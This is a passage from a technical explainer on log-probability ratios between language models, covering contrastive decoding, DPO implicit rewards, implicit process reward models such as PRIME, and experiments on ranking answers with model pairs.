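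The paper's appendix helps explain why the loops disappear. Averaged per token on Wikipedia text, the large model gives repetitive text a log-probability of −0.79, sampled text −2.93 and human-written text −3.20, so a search for probable text will find repetition. The log-ratio reverses this order, with 0.21 nats for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for human text. It clearly separates repetition from normal prose but barely separates human prose from the model's own samples.

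Subtracting a weaker model's likelihood helps only when that model has the same faults as the stronger one, but more severely. Output was highly repetitive when the same model filled both roles, and the text got worse when the small model was the numerator. Within a model family, the pair with the largest difference in size worked best. But a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, was a poor denominator, and MAUVE fell to 0.73, because its mistakes are too crude to resemble those of a large network. In summarization, subtraction gave worse results than ordinary beam search because both models' most probable summaries were already good.

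Contrastive search, a rival method, got similar benefits without a second model. It penalizes each likely next token for resembling earlier tokens in the model's internal representation. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) had four graders compare the two methods on 150 prompts, all with GPT-2 XL. The graders preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the kind of text, and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. But contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, by about 8 to 13 points out of 100.

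The study is small and Su helped develop contrastive search, but the margin is wide, and Li and colleagues had compared the two methods only with automatic metrics. Su and Xu also print a contrastive-decoding text about drone strikes in which one sentence after another begins "The drones would". This suggests that readers liked contrastive decoding largely because it reduced repetition, which a direct penalty can reduce further.

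### Subtraction as a guess at a larger model

Removing shared faults is one explanation of why subtraction works. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer another, in which the decoder guesses what a much larger model would say. Suppose that a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The small model q and the large model p are two points on that line. Going beyond p by a fraction λ − 1 of the distance between them gives the logit

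$$L_p + (\lambda - 1)(L_p - L_q)$$

If the line really is straight, this is the logit of a hypothetical model of size

$$s_p \left(\frac{s_p}{s_q}\right)^{\lambda - 1}$$

After normalization, the same logits give p × (p/q)^(λ−1), the policy that extrapolates past the numerator model p with weight λ. When p and q are Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, λ = 4/3 corresponds to a model with 32 billion parameters and λ = 2 to one with 680 billion. Chang and colleagues use the score L_p − L_q/T, where T is the small model's temperature. This is equivalent to setting λ = T/(T − 1), except that the final distribution is flatter.

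The theorem requires T to be above 1. As T falls towards 1, the hypothetical model's size grows without limit, and at exactly 1 only the log-ratio is left. The original experiments set T to 1.0 and 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem does apply to later versions, which subtract less.

The theory explains some of the practical advice. The two models should come from the same family because otherwise they differ in training data as well as size, and subtraction amplifies whatever the small model's data lacked. A wide gap in size is useful because models further apart in size support a longer extrapolation.

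The same straight line causes what Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point to bees, and both models know it. Only the large model has also noticed that "Invertebrates" is a possible answer. Invented probabilities show what happens next:

| | Bees | Invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 0.15 | 3.91 |
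| Score at λ = 1.5, before normalization | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Score at λ = 2, before normalization | 0.82 | 5.00 |

The mask doesn't help, because "Invertebrates" at 0.10 is above the threshold of 0.07. At a weight of 1.5, "Bees" is barely ahead of "Invertebrates", and at 2 it is behind by a factor of six. The problem is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so an answer already at 0.70 can gain at most another 0.36 nats, however large the model becomes. For a rare answer that has just gained 3.9 nats, linear extrapolation predicts a gain of 3.9 more. In a real model family, that curve has to flatten.

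Chang and colleagues' alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, fits a curve that levels off to next-token probabilities as model size increases. They collected these probabilities from Pythia models of several sizes and fine-tuned the smallest one so that subtracting its logits gives the estimated limit of each curve. The method takes the same compute to run as contrastive decoding.

One comparison in the paper directly tests the diagnosis of obvious blindness using QASC, a set of science questions that come with relevant facts. Supplying the facts makes the questions easier. Without them, contrastive decoding lowered the perplexity of the correct answers from 8.13 to 7.74, and the new method lowered it to 7.77. With them, contrastive decoding barely changed it (5.70 to 5.69), while the new method lowered it to 5.02. Obvious blindness predicts this pattern, since subtraction should help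 least with answers that the small model can also find.

The hypothetical larger model is only an approximation, because subtraction evidently moves the probabilities in a direction that often resembles an increase in model size, but by amounts that don't match any single larger model. On ARC, another set of science questions, contrastive decoding lowered the 6.9-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 4.43 to 4.38, whereas a real Pythia model with 12 billion parameters reached 4.06. On CommonsenseQA, contrastive decoding reached a perplexity of 6.18, far better than the 12-billion-parameter model's 8.14.

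### Reasoning and factual recall

Li and colleagues focused on open-ended writing. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to questions with right answers. They mainly paired LLaMA-65B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same design. They kept the mask but used the milder score p × (p/q)^(λ−1), with λ at 1.5, so the large model's own probability still counted.

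Under this rule a second-choice token B overtakes the large model's first choice A only if

$$(\lambda - 1)\left[\log\frac{p(B)}{q(B)} - \log\frac{p(A)}{q(A)}\right] > \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

If A is twice as probable as B, B's log-ratio must be at least 1.39 nats higher than A's for B to score as high. The output seldom changes where the large model is confident.

| Task | Standard decoding (%) | Contrastive decoding (%) | Change (points) |
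|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 51.0 | 56.8 | +5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 56.1 | 59.5 | +3.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 84.2 | 87.4 | +3.2 |
| StrategyQA, questions needing several facts | 69.5 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 10.6 | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 | −0.4 |
| Bare arithmetic expressions | 58.4 | 57.6 | −0.8 |
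| SVAMP, simpler word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 | −1.3 |
| OpenBookQA, factual recall | 60.0 | 57.8 | −2.2 |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 72.2 | 69.9 | −2.3 |

Contrastive decoding consistently improved GSM8K results only with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps. O'Brien and Lewis also found that it copied less of the question into the working. They read 100 answers from each method and found that contrastive decoding produced fewer skipped steps (20 against 22) and fewer misunderstandings (21 against 24), but more arithmetic slips (8 against 4). Each of these counts is too small to be strong evidence on its own, though the increase in arithmetic slips is consistent with the slight loss on bare expressions.

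Obvious blindness would explain part of this pattern. When both models assign high probability to the right answer, as with an easy sum or a well-known fact, its log-ratio is near zero, and any competing answer with appreciable probability only under the large model gets a boost. Planning the steps of a word problem is closer to a skill that only the large model has. MATH fits neither description, and O'Brien and Lewis suggest that its problems were too hard for both models, which left no difference to amplify.

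The results also show limits to the extrapolation account. Chang and colleagues' formula equates this pair at a weight of 1.5 with a LLaMA model of about 430 billion parameters. Going from LLaMA-30B to LLaMA-65B added almost 16 points on GSM8K, so a further sixfold increase in size would presumably add more than 5.8 points. At a weight of 2, the hypothetical model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but accuracy fell to 44.6%, well below standard decoding. The best score, 57.7%, came at a weight of only 1.25.

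The subtracted model has to be weak, but it can be weak from limited training as well as from small size. Subtracting a fully trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lowered the 65B model's GSM8K score to 49.9%. Subtracting a checkpoint of the same 7B model from a tenth of the way through training raised the score to 57.0%, slightly higher than subtracting the 1.5B model did. During the rest of its training, the 7B model apparently learned too much of what the 65B model uses to solve these problems.

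### Tests on newer models

The evidence for contrastive decoding's original pairing of a large model with a small one is old. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still cites the 2023 result when it credits the method with better reasoning. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) also tested an old model, Llama-2 7B, after fine-tuning it with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. Subtracting TinyLlama-1.1B raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.1% to 28.4%. The paper's own variant, which subtracts a Llama-2 7B model instead, reached 33.1%. Subtracting the smallest available model is therefore not always best for fine-tuned models.

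In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the log-ratio between the two models in more recent pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B model and Qwen3-8B with a 1.7B model. On maths and general-knowledge questions, the log-ratio at the token that contrastive decoding ranked first was below 0.25 nats at 64% of positions and below 1 nat at 81%, but reached 8 nats or more at 3%. The two models agree closely on most tokens, and nearly all of the method's influence comes from a small minority of them.

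Running the second model adds computation at every token. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that their 1.5B model added about 3% to the computation of the 65B one. The newer pairs are much closer in size, and Liu and colleagues found that the Llama model alone generated text about 1.3 times as fast as the pair. They made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast, without changing the distribution of its output, by having a lightweight network draft several tokens ahead and both models check the draft. Drafting speeds up the large model even more when it runs alone, so adding the second model still slows generation.

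If only a few positions matter, a decoder could subtract only there. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Qwen3 reasoning models. Its decoder measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its top candidates and subtracts only where the spread is unusually even compared with recent tokens. The subtracted likelihood comes from the same model, given a copy of its own reasoning in which a meaningless placeholder replaces the tokens it had been most confident about. This is closer to the 2015 objective, which compared a model given the message with one that was not, than to a contrast between model sizes.

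Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5 percentage points in all twelve combinations of three models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and four mathematics competitions. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 73.8% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and from 44.6% to 47.9% on HMMT, a harder contest. Tang and colleagues chose their thresholds on the 2025 AIME, so the gains there are probably overstated, but they kept the same settings for the other three competitions. The consistent direction is more persuasive than any single figure because each exam is short. Five points on the 30-problem AIME is only one and a half problems, averaged over eight attempts.

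So subtraction can still improve the reasoning of recent open models, but the best evidence comes from using a damaged context and subtracting only at selected tokens. It doesn't establish that subtracting a small model at every token would help them as it helped LLaMA-65B. It may not, because today's small models are much better than those of 2022 and have fewer of the crude faults that subtraction removes. *LightReasoner* (2025) criticizes contrastive decoding for needing a wide gap in ability between the two models and for the extra computation of running the second one at every step. It instead uses the contrast between the models during training, so that the large model can afterwards run alone.

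## Why is the ratio between a trained model and its starting point read as a reward?

Given a reward, an anchor model and a penalty for drifting from the anchor, there is exactly one best policy. Most of the reward can be worked out from that policy and the anchor, which is why researchers read the log-ratio between a trained model and its starting point as a reward. This reading is easy to overstate, because the same calculation works for any two models, including a model that training made worse.

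### From the policy back to the reward

Suppose training maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for log-ratio rewards with a general reward in place of the log-ratio and β in place of α. Z(x) is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

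$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is therefore β times the log-ratio, plus a constant that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In this invented example, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.5:

| Question | Answer | Starting model | Best policy | β × log-ratio | Constant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
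| Hard | right | 0.20 | 0.649 | +0.59 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Hard | wrong | 0.80 | 0.351 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Easy | right | 0.80 | 0.967 | +0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Easy | wrong | 0.20 | 0.033 | −0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

For each question, the two implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

### How DPO uses the inversion

Before 2023, developers usually did preference training in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss. The obstacle to doing so was the constant Z(x), which nobody can compute because it is a sum over every possible answer.

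Their way round it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of 1 in reward means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is part of both rewards and cancels. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

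$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss can be computed directly from the two models. They are identical at the start of training, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The update is weighted by how wrong the current ranking is, with a weight of 0.5 at first and about 0.05 once the preferred answer's reward leads by 3. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

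The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. Human judges who compared the two models directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Later work found failures that did not appear in these tests, but the experiments showed that a policy and its starting model can replace a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model equals β times the log-ratio of some policy to the starting model, up to a constant for each prompt.

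### The missing scale and constant

The constant that cancels in the loss is also missing from the finished model. In the table, right answers to the hard and easy questions both earned 1, but their implicit rewards are 0.59 and 0.09. The second is lower only because the starting model already answered the easy question well, which left little to change. If every answer to a prompt earned the same reward, every log-ratio would be zero, whether the answers were all excellent or all terrible. Implicit rewards can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but they are unsuitable for filtering a dataset of many prompts by a fixed threshold.

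The scale β is also missing from the ratio, which is the problem Feng and colleagues faced with their pair of checkpoints. The best policy in the table is the same whether a right answer earns 1 and β is 0.5, or a right answer earns 10 and β is 5. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) divides both the reward and β by β, which gives an equivalent problem where the coefficient is 1 and the log-ratio itself is the reward. β affects the size of the reward but not the ranking of answers, so it matters when someone adds an implicit reward to another reward.

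*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the optimal reward is generally unique only after some normalization. DPO normalizes by treating Z(x) as 1 for every prompt. This convention is convenient but carries no information about which prompts the model handles well.

### What a single token's log-ratio means

Since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, each token has an implicit reward of its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what it measures. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and let V(s) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from there on, after paying the KL penalty. For the best policy, a token that turns s into s′ satisfies

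$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\text{token} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{token} \mid s)} = r(s, \text{token}) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward plus the resulting change in expected future reward. In reinforcement learning, this sum is called an advantage, and it measures how much better a choice is than the outcome expected under the policy before that choice.

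For the hard question, V starts at 0.41, which is the constant in the table. If an opening step leads to a position from which the starting model would finish correctly half the time, V rises to 0.72. The step then has an advantage of 0.31, and the best policy takes it 1.84 times as often as the starting model does. A misstep that cuts the chance of success to 5% has an advantage of −0.27, and the best policy takes it 0.58 times as often. Neither step has received any reward yet, but the log-ratio is already positive for the first and negative for the second. Over a whole answer, the advantages add up to the total reward minus the constant, because the intermediate values of V cancel.

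The ratio does not determine the reward for each token, because a reward of 1 for the final answer and the same total reward spread over the tokens along the way can lead to identical advantages, and therefore to the same best policy.

To see whether a trained model behaves like this, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences between whole summaries. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post so that the offer became 250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The token log-ratios changed noticeably at both errors and little elsewhere, although the training data had no token-level labels. This is an illustration, and the paper calls its evidence qualitative.

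The theory also implies that searching for the most probable text under the trained model amounts to searching for text with high reward, with a penalty for text that is improbable under the starting model. Keeping five candidate texts during the search improved the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, answers became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overoptimization.

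When an agent uses tools or talks to people, the model doesn't fully control what happens next. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total log-ratio then no longer gives the total reward, even up to a constant, because it leaves out luck. If a web search happens to turn up the answer, the agent's expected reward rises, but none of the agent's tokens caused the rise, so no log-ratio includes it. The log-ratio of each action still equals its advantage, which is arguably better than the total reward for judging the agent's decisions because it excludes good and bad luck.

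### Any two models satisfy the formula

If the reward is the log-ratio between two models, and a KL penalty with a weight of 1 keeps the policy close to the denominator model, the best policy is the numerator model. So every language model is the best policy for the log-ratio between itself and a starting model, as long as the starting model gives every text some probability. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues state the token-level version of this result and add that the corresponding reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

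If someone fine-tuned a model on spam, its log-ratio to the original would be a reward for spam, and the fine-tuned model would be that reward's best policy. If the spam model were the anchor instead, the original model would be the best policy for the negated reward.

Any claim that the ratio measures quality must therefore rest on how the numerator model was trained. At best, the inversion recovers the reward that training optimized, including its faults. If the people who compared answers tended to favour long ones, the implicit reward will also be higher for long answers. Two released checkpoints may also differ by much more than training on one reward. Oh and colleagues score agents with pairs such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, because most developers do not release the checkpoints in between. They advise against a starting point so distant that generic differences dominate the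 log-ratio, or so close that little signal is left.

The formula also describes the best policy, but real training stops short of it. Some training programs have no KL penalty and only clip each update, which limits how far it can move a token's probability. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has an effect similar to a KL penalty. Their proof assumes that every token's probability stays within a small fraction ε of its value under the starting model. With ε at 0.2, no log-ratio could exceed 0.18 nats. But clipping normally limits each update relative to the policy just before it, so hundreds of updates can add up to far more than that. Even if the total divergence is small, the policy may not be the best one at that distance.

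Even after a successful run, the log-ratio is weak evidence of the reward for text that never came up in training. Suppose that the hard question has two equally good right answers, a common one that the starting model gives 19.9% of the time and a rare one that it gives 0.1% of the time. The best policy makes both 3.24 times as likely. But if a training run draws 500 answers from the starting model, there is a 61% chance that the rare one never appears. Its log-ratio then depends on how training on other answers happens to change its probability. Implicit rewards can therefore be unreliable for new text, a weakness that *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines.

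### Scoring steps with labels for final answers

The log-ratio can also be trained directly as a grader, without assuming that reinforcement learning found the best policy. An outcome reward model grades finished solutions, while a process reward model grades each step. Step labels are expensive. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, continues the solution several times from every step and counts how often the result is right. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations.

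Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, needed labels only for final answers. They started with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, froze one as the denominator model and trained the other as the numerator model. The training data were about 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. In one version, the loss trained σ(β × log-ratio) to predict whether a solution was correct, with β at 0.05. Another version used the DPO loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Afterwards, the same log-ratio, summed only over the tokens so far, scores an unfinished solution:

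$$S_t = \beta \sum_{i \le t} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\middle|\; y_{\le t} \right]$$

Here r(y) is β times the log-ratio of the finished solution, and the average is over the ways the denominator model q might finish it. The equation holds because the ratio p/q for the rest of the text, averaged over q's continuations, is always one. A step's reward is the change in S that the step produces.

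The proof doesn't depend on training, so this result also holds for any two language models. It guarantees that the score of an unfinished solution is consistent with the scores the same pair would give to all its possible endings. It doesn't guarantee that those scores are correct, and training covered only a few of the endings. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that the loss fits a total for the whole solution, whereas the grader's users rely on partial sums.

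S is an exponential average of the final reward, not the exact expectation Yuan and colleagues describe, so it gives extra weight to the endings with the highest reward. Suppose right solutions score 1 more than wrong ones. With β at 0.05, a half-finished solution that q would complete correctly one time in eight scores only 0.10 below a finished right one. An ordinary average would put it 0.875 below. S is therefore closer to a measure of whether q can still complete a solution correctly than of how likely it is to do so.

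In the main test, three models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to every problem in a 500-problem set. The grader scored each solution by its weakest step and picked the one with the highest score. These accuracies are averages over the three models and, where a grader chose, over the three numbers of solutions:

| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One solution, no grader | 39.1 |
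| Log-probability under the untrained Llama model | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same data | 47.8 |
| Log-ratio trained to predict correctness | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio trained with the DPO loss | 50.4 |

The version trained to predict correctness slightly beat Math-Shepherd, using about 1/39 of the computation. But the untrained model's log-probability, with no subtraction, already achieved more than half of the best grader's improvement. Removing the denominator model from both training and scoring left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 50.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels for final answers can train a step grader, but it does little to show that the grader has to be a ratio.

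The best graders had also become worse at solving maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the problems before this training, 25.8% after training with the DPO loss, and 28.6% after training to predict correctness. A third loss, KTO, produced the worst grader but the only model that got better at solving problems, at 46.6%. If the numerator models of the best graders were close to the best policy for a reward that favours correct solutions, they should have solved more problems than before. Presumably the losses shaped the log-ratio on the sampled solutions but did not stop probability from moving to other text. A log-ratio can evidently be a useful grader even when its numerator model is a poor policy.

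### Training on the step scores

A grader that picks among finished solutions has no influence on what the models write. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used the same kind of grader to train a policy, in a method called PRIME. The policy, the numerator model and the denominator model all start as copies of one model, so every token's reward is zero at first. The denominator model stays fixed. Each round of training goes as follows:

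1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 maths or coding problems.
2. A program checks the answers against known solutions or runs the code on tests. It discards problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The numerator and denominator models score every token of the remaining answers.
4. The numerator model trains on the new results, so that its log-ratio better predicts which answers are correct.
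5. The policy trains on two signals, the checker's verdict on the answer and the sum of the token rewards from each token to the end. Both count relative to the policy's other answers to the same problem, which is meant to cancel the constant for each prompt.

There is no KL penalty, so no anchor model either, although clipping limits each update.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model, which averaged 28.8% on seven maths and coding benchmarks after some fine-tuning on worked solutions. After 240 rounds of training, the average rose to 36.9% with the checker's reward alone and 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached the same training reward as the checker alone in 40% as many rounds. Each round took 680 seconds instead of 531, so training was about twice as fast overall. PRIME's gains were smaller with other reinforcement learning algorithms, at 1.7 to 3.6 points. The grader's size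 had little effect. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, graders of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to maths averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

PRIME keeps training its numerator model because the policy's answers change. A fixed grader is trained on one set of answers but soon has to score others, including some that the policy produces because the grader scores them too highly. Cui, Yuan and colleagues tested this with a grader already trained on 500,000 additional examples. At first it could accurately tell correct answers from wrong ones, but without updates it got steadily worse as the policy trained. Its accuracy rose when they updated it. An updated grader that started as a copy of the policy did better than either, probably because it had learned only from the policy's own answers.

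Updating the reward model takes little extra work because the checker has already graded every answer to train the policy. A conventional process reward model would need new step labels in every round.

The grader's accuracy matters more than one of the paper's arguments implies. The paper likens the token rewards to potential-based shaping, which gives out reward early to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee requires the early rewards to add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt. In PRIME they add up to the grader's score for the whole answer, which varies. This does no harm if the grader is accurate, because it adds to the lead of correct answers, but an inaccurate grader can change which answer gets the most reward.

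PRIME therefore needs a steady supply of reliable scores. These need not be binary, since its coding reward is the fraction of tests passed, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) is slightly too strict in describing PRIME as applicable only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. That paper's alternative for agents learns from comparisons between whole runs, using a DPO-style loss. Its denominator model is the policy from just before the latest update, so the starting point moves with the policy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues had also tried a moving denominator in PRIME and found that it gave about the same reward during training as a fixed one.

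## When does the ratio rank text correctly?

Researchers test how well a reward judges text by using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair already marked as better. The reward's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The accuracy of log-ratios has ranged from 2% to slightly above that of a reward model built for the purpose. No policy has been trained against the reward at this stage, so the mistakes come only from the two scoring models.

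### The strong-over-weak hypothesis

*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), first posted as *CDR*, scored 221 pairs of models. It used ten models from the Llama-3 8B family and eleven from the Mistral 7B family, and paired models only within a family. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and most of these had then been trained on preferences by one of ten methods.

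Xu and colleagues found that the log-ratio of two models ranked answers more accurately the further the numerator model was ahead of the denominator model in suiting human preferences. They call this the strong-over-weak hypothesis. They measured how well each model suits human preferences with ArenaHard, where a judge model compares its answers with those of a reference model. They measured the log-ratio's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,850 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons, safety and reasoning, and the overall score is the average accuracy over the four areas. When the two models scored about the same on ArenaHard, accuracy was about 50%.

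They describe the correlation as strong, but part of it probably comes from the experiment's design. The 221 pairs consist of 100 Llama pairs and 121 Mistral pairs. These counts are the squares of ten and eleven, so they seem to include each pair in both orders and each model paired with itself. Swapping numerator and denominator reverses every ranking, so a pair that scores 70% in one order scores 30% in the other. Even if every strong-over-weak pair scored exactly 70%, regardless of the gap between its models, the correlation over all pairs would be about 0.87, assuming the gaps were evenly spread.

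Comparisons between denominators are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested models from iterative DPO, which runs DPO several times, starting each round from the previous round's model. By the DPO identity, the log-ratio of the latest model to the previous round's model should recover the reward that the latest round optimized. But the base model was consistently a better denominator than the previous round's model.

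This is less surprising than it looks, because log-ratios along a chain of training stages add up:

$$\log \frac{p_2}{p_0} = \log \frac{p_2}{p_1} + \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Replacing p₁ with p₀ in the denominator adds the earlier stage's log-ratio. The Llama base model scored 0 on ArenaHard, and the last DPO round raised the model's score only from 35.9 to 41.2. The last round's log-ratio therefore covers only a small part of what the model had learned about good answers.

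The hypothesis also holds for models that DPO theory doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues point out that five of the ten preference methods don't use a reference model in their loss. Nearly any preference-tuned model in the numerator still gave a useful ranking when the denominator was a base or SFT model.

### When a weaker denominator hurts

Another set of Mistral models gave the opposite result. It consisted of a base model, an SFT model trained from it, and a DPO model trained from the SFT model. These are their RewardBench accuracies in percent, with two conventional reward models for comparison:

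| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Reward model trained from Mistral-7B | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| ArmoRM, a leading reward model in 2024 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |

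Here the SFT model, the denominator that DPO theory prescribes, beat the weaker base model by five points overall and by almost 20 on safety. The log-ratio of DPO over base is the sum of the log-ratios of DPO over SFT and SFT over base. The SFT stage had taught the model almost nothing about safety, and its log-ratio ranks only 52.8% of safety pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. Adding it therefore dilutes a useful signal with unrelated changes. The weaker denominator helps on hard chat, where the SFT stage ranks better than the DPO stage. A weaker denominator is therefore worth using only if the extra training stage improved the quality that the ranking is meant to judge.

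A high benchmark score can also come from something other than the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest ArenaHard score of the ten Llama models, 22.3, but its log-ratios didn't follow the trend. Xu and colleagues suspect that more intensive supervised training had raised its score without making it better aligned with human preferences.

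They recommend a base or SFT model as the denominator and a model from the same family as the numerator, ideally one tuned from that same SFT model. Unrelated models differ in many ways besides how well they match human preferences, so a benchmark gap between them is harder to interpret. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment can't confirm it because every pair came from a single family.

The prompt also matters. Putting "You are a helpful AI assistant" before every question, for both models, raised the score of DPO over SFT on reasoning from 73.8% to 87.8%. Xu and colleagues then added instructions and worked examples for each area, and used another model to decide which area a prompt belonged to. This raised the overall score to 82.6%, above that of the reward model trained from Mistral-7B. They compared versions of the instructions on RewardBench itself, so that figure may be slightly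 too high. However, safety rules they tuned on a different dataset did almost as well on safety, scoring 89.8% against 91.0%.

When the researchers prompted the DPO model to pick the better answer, using the same instructions, it scored 50%. The log-ratio evidently captures preferences that direct prompting does not elicit. A log-ratio can also come from a single model, run with and without safety instructions in its prompt. This scored 82.3% on safety but only 50 to 58% in the other areas, because the two prompts differed only in the safety instructions.

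### Using the ranking to label training data

Xu and colleagues next used log-ratios to produce training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt. They used a log-ratio of two Mistral models to pick the best one and paired it with a random answer from the rest, after applying a length threshold to keep the pairs balanced. They then trained the Llama model on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. AlpacaEval 2, like ArenaHard, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, but the figures here correct for the judge's bias towards long answers.

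| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | ArenaHard (%) | Length on AlpacaEval (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1,899 |
| SFT over base | 23.3 | 23.5 | 1,720 |
| DPO over SFT | 39.9 | 34.6 | 2,008 |
| DPO over SFT, instructions suited to each prompt | 40.7 | 37.4 | 2,229 |
| DPO over SFT, safety instructions on every prompt | 30.0 | 39.4 | 2,850 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 30.6 | 1,651 |

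The log-ratio of DPO to SFT was clearly useful, although neither Mistral model had been trained to grade text. The log-ratio of SFT to base ranked 67% of RewardBench pairs correctly but was almost useless as a labeller. Picking the best of 32 answers is already a mild form of optimization, and it depends on the very top of the ranking, which a test on pairs barely measures.

Longer answers may explain much of the log-ratio's apparent win over ArmoRM on ArenaHard. Xu and colleagues tried four versions of the DPO-over-SFT labels, including one with maths and coding instructions on every prompt. Across the four, the ArenaHard score rose with the length of the trained model's answers. With safety instructions on every prompt, answers grew by half and the ArenaHard score was the highest of all, but the length-corrected AlpacaEval score was ten points lower than with no instructions. On that measure,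 ArmoRM's labels did far better than those from any log-ratio.

### Implicit rewards against explicit ones

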